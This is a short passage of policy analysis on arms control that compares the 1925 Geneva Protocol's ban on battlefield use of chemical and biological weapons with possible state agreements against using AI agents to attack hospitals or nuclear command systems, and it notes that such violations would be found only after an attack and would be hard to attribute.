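States can sometimes avoid these problems by banning a use of a technology rather than the technology itself. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep them, and use on a battlefield is much easier to see than a hidden stockpile. Governments could similarly agree not to use AI agents against hospitals or nuclear command systems, and such an agreement would not require inspecting models. However, they would discover a violation only after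 the attack and would then have to work out who had launched it.
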